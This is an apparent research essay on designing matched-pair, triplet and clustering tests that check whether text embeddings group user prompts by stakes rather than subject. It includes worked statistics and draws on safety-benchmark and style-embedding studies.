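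Both models are now old, but Röttger and colleagues found that they reacted too strongly to certain words, and an embedding could make the same mistake. XSTest can't test stakes itself because its vocabulary stays nearly fixed while the subject changes, from software to murder. Following its example, though, a test of stakes could include some low-stakes prompts that sound alarming, such as "My phone is dying. Should I charge it now?", and some high-stakes prompts that sound calm.

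Later benchmarks hold more of the prompt constant. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the question the same and varies the context, which includes who is asking and why. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the benchmark places each of 450 questions in a safe and an unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations. Context had a large effect on what people considered safe to answer. Seven language models agreed with the majority in 78% to 89% of cases.

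An analyst could write stakes pairs in the same way, putting "I'm writing a school report" or "My toddler has a fever" before an identical question about paracetamol. This controls wording very well. But the benchmark's labels concern whether a model should answer a harmful-looking question, and it should answer both paracetamol prompts. *OpenSafeIntent*, a benchmark from July 2026, has a similar focus, keeping the task fixed and varying the user's intent from benign to malicious. Its averages hid important failures, because a model could look safe overall while treating matched versions of a task inconsistently. For stakes too, the analyst should count how many pairs are clustered correctly, as well as how many prompts are.

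If every low-stakes prompt mentions a school report or a quiz, the pairs may end up testing for those words. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a study of safety judgements about images and text, uses groups of four to avoid a similar problem. One group crosses two images of lifting equipment, only one of which shows damage, with two requests, one to lift a load and one to give a lesson without a load. The change of request affects the risk differently for the two images. The earlier mushrooms and carrots can form such a group:

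| | For dinner | For a pub quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Wild mushrooms with white gills | High stakes | Low stakes |
| Carrots with green tops | Low stakes | Low stakes |

With 1 for high stakes and 0 for low, the interaction is the effect of the purpose for mushrooms minus its effect for carrots:

$$\Delta = (1-0)-(0-0) = 1$$

An embedding that captures only "dinner" would group the carrots for dinner with the mushrooms for dinner, and one that captures only "mushrooms" would group the quiz question with the mushrooms for dinner. The embedding has to represent the combination of "mushrooms" and "dinner" to place all four prompts correctly.

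### Triplets that set stakes against subject

The quickest test of an embedding uses triplets, which require no clustering. Each prompt serves as an anchor, and the embedding must place it closer to a prompt with the same stakes on another subject than to its own partner:

| Role | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Anchor | What paracetamol dose can I give my feverish toddler tonight? |
| Same stakes, other subject | My passport runs out in two months. Will Thailand let me in tomorrow? |
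| Other stakes, same subject | What is the usual paracetamol dose for a toddler? It's for a school report. |

Random distances would pass 50% of the triplets. An embedding dominated by subject would pass almost none, because the partner shares the subject and most of the words. The analyst can then run the same triplets with subject as the goal, which reverses the correct answer, as Peng and colleagues did in their intent and emotion test.

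The closest precedent comes from research on writing style. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, wanted embeddings that place texts close together when their style is similar, whatever they are about. In their test, the anchor might be an informal sentence. One candidate is an informal sentence with different content, and the other is a formal paraphrase of the anchor. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the language model RoBERTa before training and for the best version after it:

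| Style | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or informal | 9 | 69 |
| Complex or simple | 1 | 24 |
| Digits in place of letters | 13 | 3 |
| Contractions or full forms | 0 | 4 |
| All four | 5 | 42 |

In another test, where content couldn't help, the untrained model matched sentences by style 80% of the time. Its embeddings therefore contained a good deal of information about style, but content nearly always outweighed it. The same could easily be true of stakes.

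Wegmann and colleagues trained their model to recognise which of two Reddit posts had the same author as a third. When the wrong post in training came from the same conversation as the third, the model could learn little from the topic, and it scored 42%. When they drew the wrong post at random, it scored only 24%. Training on stakes could use the matched partner as the wrong answer, much as Myntti and colleagues did with paraphrases. Later work on style still treats topic as the main confounder. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), a benchmark of style embeddings, describes this kind of content control as a remedy for representations that conflate style and topic.

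Their test guarantees only that one sentence in each pair is more formal than the other, so the candidate with the "same" style may not be the closer one in style. A test of stakes could have the same problem, because the more serious of two cooking prompts might risk a ruined dinner while the less serious of two medical prompts risks a missed appointment. Raters should therefore place every prompt on one scale for all subjects, and the analyst should keep only pairs with one prompt near each end.

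### Why the whole set also needs clustering

Triplets and clusters can give different answers, as the opening toy example shows when extended to 50 subjects with one pair of prompts on each. Every subject lies at a distance r from the centre in its own direction, at right angles to the others, and another coordinate is b for high stakes and −b for low stakes. The squared distance from a prompt to its partner is 4b², and the squared distance to a prompt with the same stakes on another subject is 2r². The embedding passes the triplets only if the second distance is smaller, which requires b to be greater than about 0.71r.

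K-means with two clusters needs much less. These are the inertias for the 100 prompts:

| Number of clusters | Following stakes | Keeping subjects whole | Stakes has the lower inertia if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98r² | 96r² + 100b² | b > 0.14r |
| 50 | 50r² | 100b² | b > 0.71r |

If b is 0.3r, the embedding fails every triplet, but splitting the prompts by stakes still beats any two-way split that keeps each subject whole. This is because two clusters can't capture much of the difference among 50 subjects, while the high-stakes prompts all differ from the low-stakes ones in the same direction. With 50 clusters the advantage disappears, and the threshold is the same as for triplets. The analyst should therefore cluster the whole set twice, once with two clusters and once with about as many clusters as subjects.

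The style experiment suggests that a low triplet score doesn't rule out useful clusters. When Wegmann and colleagues used their best embedding to divide 14,756 posts into seven groups, 46% of pairs of posts by the same author fell into the same group, compared with 20% by chance. But the clearest patterns were in spelling and punctuation. In one group, 97% of the posts lacked final punctuation. An analyst who finds two clean clusters of prompts should check for similarly superficial explanations.

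To score the clusters, the analyst needs both the V-measure and the information within subjects. Return to 50 medical and 50 cooking prompts, but now with 25 high-stakes and 25 low-stakes prompts on each subject. The first row of the table shows the original, unmatched collection for comparison:

| Clustering | V against stakes | Information within subjects, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Unmatched collection, one cluster per subject | 0.53 | 0.00 |
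| One cluster per subject | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two clusters, 80% correct on each subject | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Prompts that ask for an amount, and all others | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Four clusters, one per subject and level | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| One cluster per level of stakes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the third row, one cluster holds 20 of the 25 high-stakes prompts and 5 of the 25 low-stakes prompts on each subject. The remaining uncertainty about a prompt's stakes is 0.72 bits, so the clusters provide 0.28 bits of information.

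The fourth row is a hypothetical case in which 20 of the high-stakes medical prompts ask for an amount, such as a dose, but only 5 of the low-stakes ones do. In cooking the numbers are reversed, because most questions about amounts concern flour or sugar. The clusters are related to stakes within each subject, but in opposite directions, so a safety team couldn't use them without also knowing the subject. The V-measure of 0 shows this problem, but the conditional information alone would not.

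The clustering in the fifth row separates the levels perfectly, but no cluster contains both medical and cooking prompts. Conditional information is again at its maximum, while V falls to 0.67 because each level is split across two clusters.

Chance also raises the conditional information when there are few prompts per subject. If a subject has five pairs and its ten prompts divide evenly between two clusters, random stakes labels give an average of 0.09 bits. With only one pair, the measure is almost useless, because any pair split between two clusters scores a full bit regardless of which prompt is in which cluster. The analyst can estimate the chance level by shuffling the stakes labels within each subject many times and recomputing the score each time.

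### Checking the labels

The history of conditional sentence similarity shows that a test of this kind depends on correct labels. In *C-STS*, Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023) had people judge how similar two sentences are in a stated respect. For example, a sentence about a windsurfer and one about a surfer are very similar in "the base of the object", since both people stand on a board, but dissimilar in "the way the object is propelled". For each pair, workers wrote one condition under which the sentences are similar and one under which they are dissimilar, and others rated the similarity from 1 to 5. The collection has 18,908 examples.

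Embedding models not trained on the task did no better than chance. Their rank correlations with the human ratings, multiplied by 100, were between −1.8 and 1.9, although two of these models scored above 85 on ordinary sentence similarity. The best model trained on the task reached 47.5, and GPT-4 reached 43.6.

A year later, Tu, Xu and colleagues relabeled the validation set and found discrepancies in 55% of the examples (*Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, 2024). Some of the original labels were wrong, some conditions made little sense, and the task was not clearly defined. The models' low scores were therefore partly due to flaws in the test. They also improved the results considerably by having a language model turn each condition into a question and training on the answers, which is close to InBedder's approach.

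Stakes are at least as open to interpretation as similarity, so raters need a definition with examples. They should see one prompt at a time, in random order, without the writer's intended label. If they saw both paracetamol prompts together, they could easily guess which one the writer meant to be serious. The reviewers in *Guarding with Judgment* likewise judge each member of a pair from its own content before they check how the two judgements relate.

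Raters can also react to wording, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) offers a way to detect this. In its test, ratings should be similar for prompts that make the same request in different words, and should differ in a predictable direction for prompts on one theme that differ in a meaningful way. To check ratings of stakes, the analyst could add a calm and an anxious version of the parent's question. A rater who rates the anxious version much higher is probably judging tone.

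Wrong labels on a few pairs make a larger share of the triplets wrong. If one pair in ten has its labels reversed, a triplet, which uses two pairs, is wrong when exactly one of them is reversed. The probability of this is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so an embedding that represents every prompt's stakes correctly could still fail 18% of the triplets. Discarding a pair that raters disagree about is better than settling it by a narrow majority.

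### Words, goals and chance

The analyst also has to check how much the words alone reveal about the stakes. Telltale words remained in McKenzie and colleagues' data even after filtering, and matched pairs can have the same problem. In the opening table, every low-stakes prompt gives a harmless reason for asking: a school report, a pub quiz, a class or a novel. To measure this, the analyst can train a simple classifier on the word counts of the prompts on 40 subjects and test how well it predicts the stakes of those on the other 10.

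If the classifier is right much more than half of the time, the pairs use the same words to signal the stakes across subjects, and the analyst should rewrite them with more varied reasons. Its accuracy needn't fall to 50%, since something in the text has to indicate the stakes. But if the clusters match the stakes labels no better than the classifier's predictions do, the clusters provide no evidence of anything beyond those words.

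As controls, the analyst should also try several wordings of the goal, as in the study by Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, and a meaningless string in its place, as in the study by Myntti and colleagues. The analyst can then compare how many matched pairs each version separates.

The number of triplets can make the result look far more certain than it is. With 50 subjects and five pairs on each, each of the 500 prompts has one partner and 245 prompts with the same stakes on other subjects, which makes 122,500 triplets. If these were independent, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. But they aren't independent, because many of them share prompts. If success depended entirely on the anchor's subject, there would in effect be only 50 observations, and the margin would be about 14 points.

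Resampling by subject gives a more realistic margin. The analyst draws 50 subjects at random, allowing repeats, takes all the prompts on each, and computes the score again. Two draws of the same subject must not be treated as different subjects, or some triplets would compare a prompt with its own copy. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores show how much the result depends on the choice of subjects. Because of this dependence, adding subjects usually narrows the margin more than adding pairs on existing subjects.

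### When subject and stakes really are linked

Someone might object that such a test is artificial. Medical questions are more serious on average than cooking questions, so a prompt's subject is useful evidence about its stakes. The matched set removes this evidence by giving every subject the same number of high-stakes and low-stakes prompts. An embedding that relies on the subject could therefore score 0 on the test and still be useful in practice.

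In some collections, a prompt's subject is a good guide to its stakes. In the opening example, a team that gave all 50 medical prompts a second check would find 45 of the 50 high-stakes prompts, and only five checks would go to prompts that weren't high-stakes. If subject always predicted stakes this well, grouping by subject might be good enough.

The link between subject and stakes seems to be much weaker in real conversations. In the Stanford group's study, most conversations were not high-stakes even in the domain with the highest average criticality. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) describes the harms of personal advice on finance and health as dependent on context, which fits the earlier finding that the same answer can be much less safe for a vulnerable user. Even in the opening example, a team that relied on subject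 would miss all five serious cooking prompts, one of which might be about the wild mushrooms.

The objection also asks the test to do something it isn't for. Matched pairs can't estimate how many high-stakes prompts a clustering would find in practice, because their mix of prompts is unrealistic. They show whether the clusters respond to stakes at all, which is hard to see when stakes and subject go together. An analyst can report the contribution of subject separately, because the information adds up:

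$$I(C;K,S) = I(C;S) + I(C;K|S)$$

The left side is the total information that subject and cluster together provide about stakes. In the opening example, subject provides 0.531 bits and the clusters add nothing. Clusters that followed stakes perfectly would add the remaining 0.469 bits. A team can therefore use the link between medicine and high stakes without attributing that link to the clusters.

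The objection still holds for subjects on which one level of stakes hardly occurs. Nearly everyone who asks what to do about their own sudden chest pain has a lot at stake, so a matching low-stakes prompt would have to mention a novel or a school report, and the pair would mostly test whether the clustering picks up such phrases. It is better to leave these subjects out and limit the conclusion to subjects on which people ask both high-stakes and low-stakes questions.

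To find such subjects in real conversations, the analyst can search for prompts that an ordinary embedding places close together but that raters judge to have different stakes. The search should use a different embedding model from the one being tested, because pairs that a model places close together are unusually hard for that model to separate. Real pairs will be less alike than pairs written for the test, but they can show whether a result holds for questions people actually ask.
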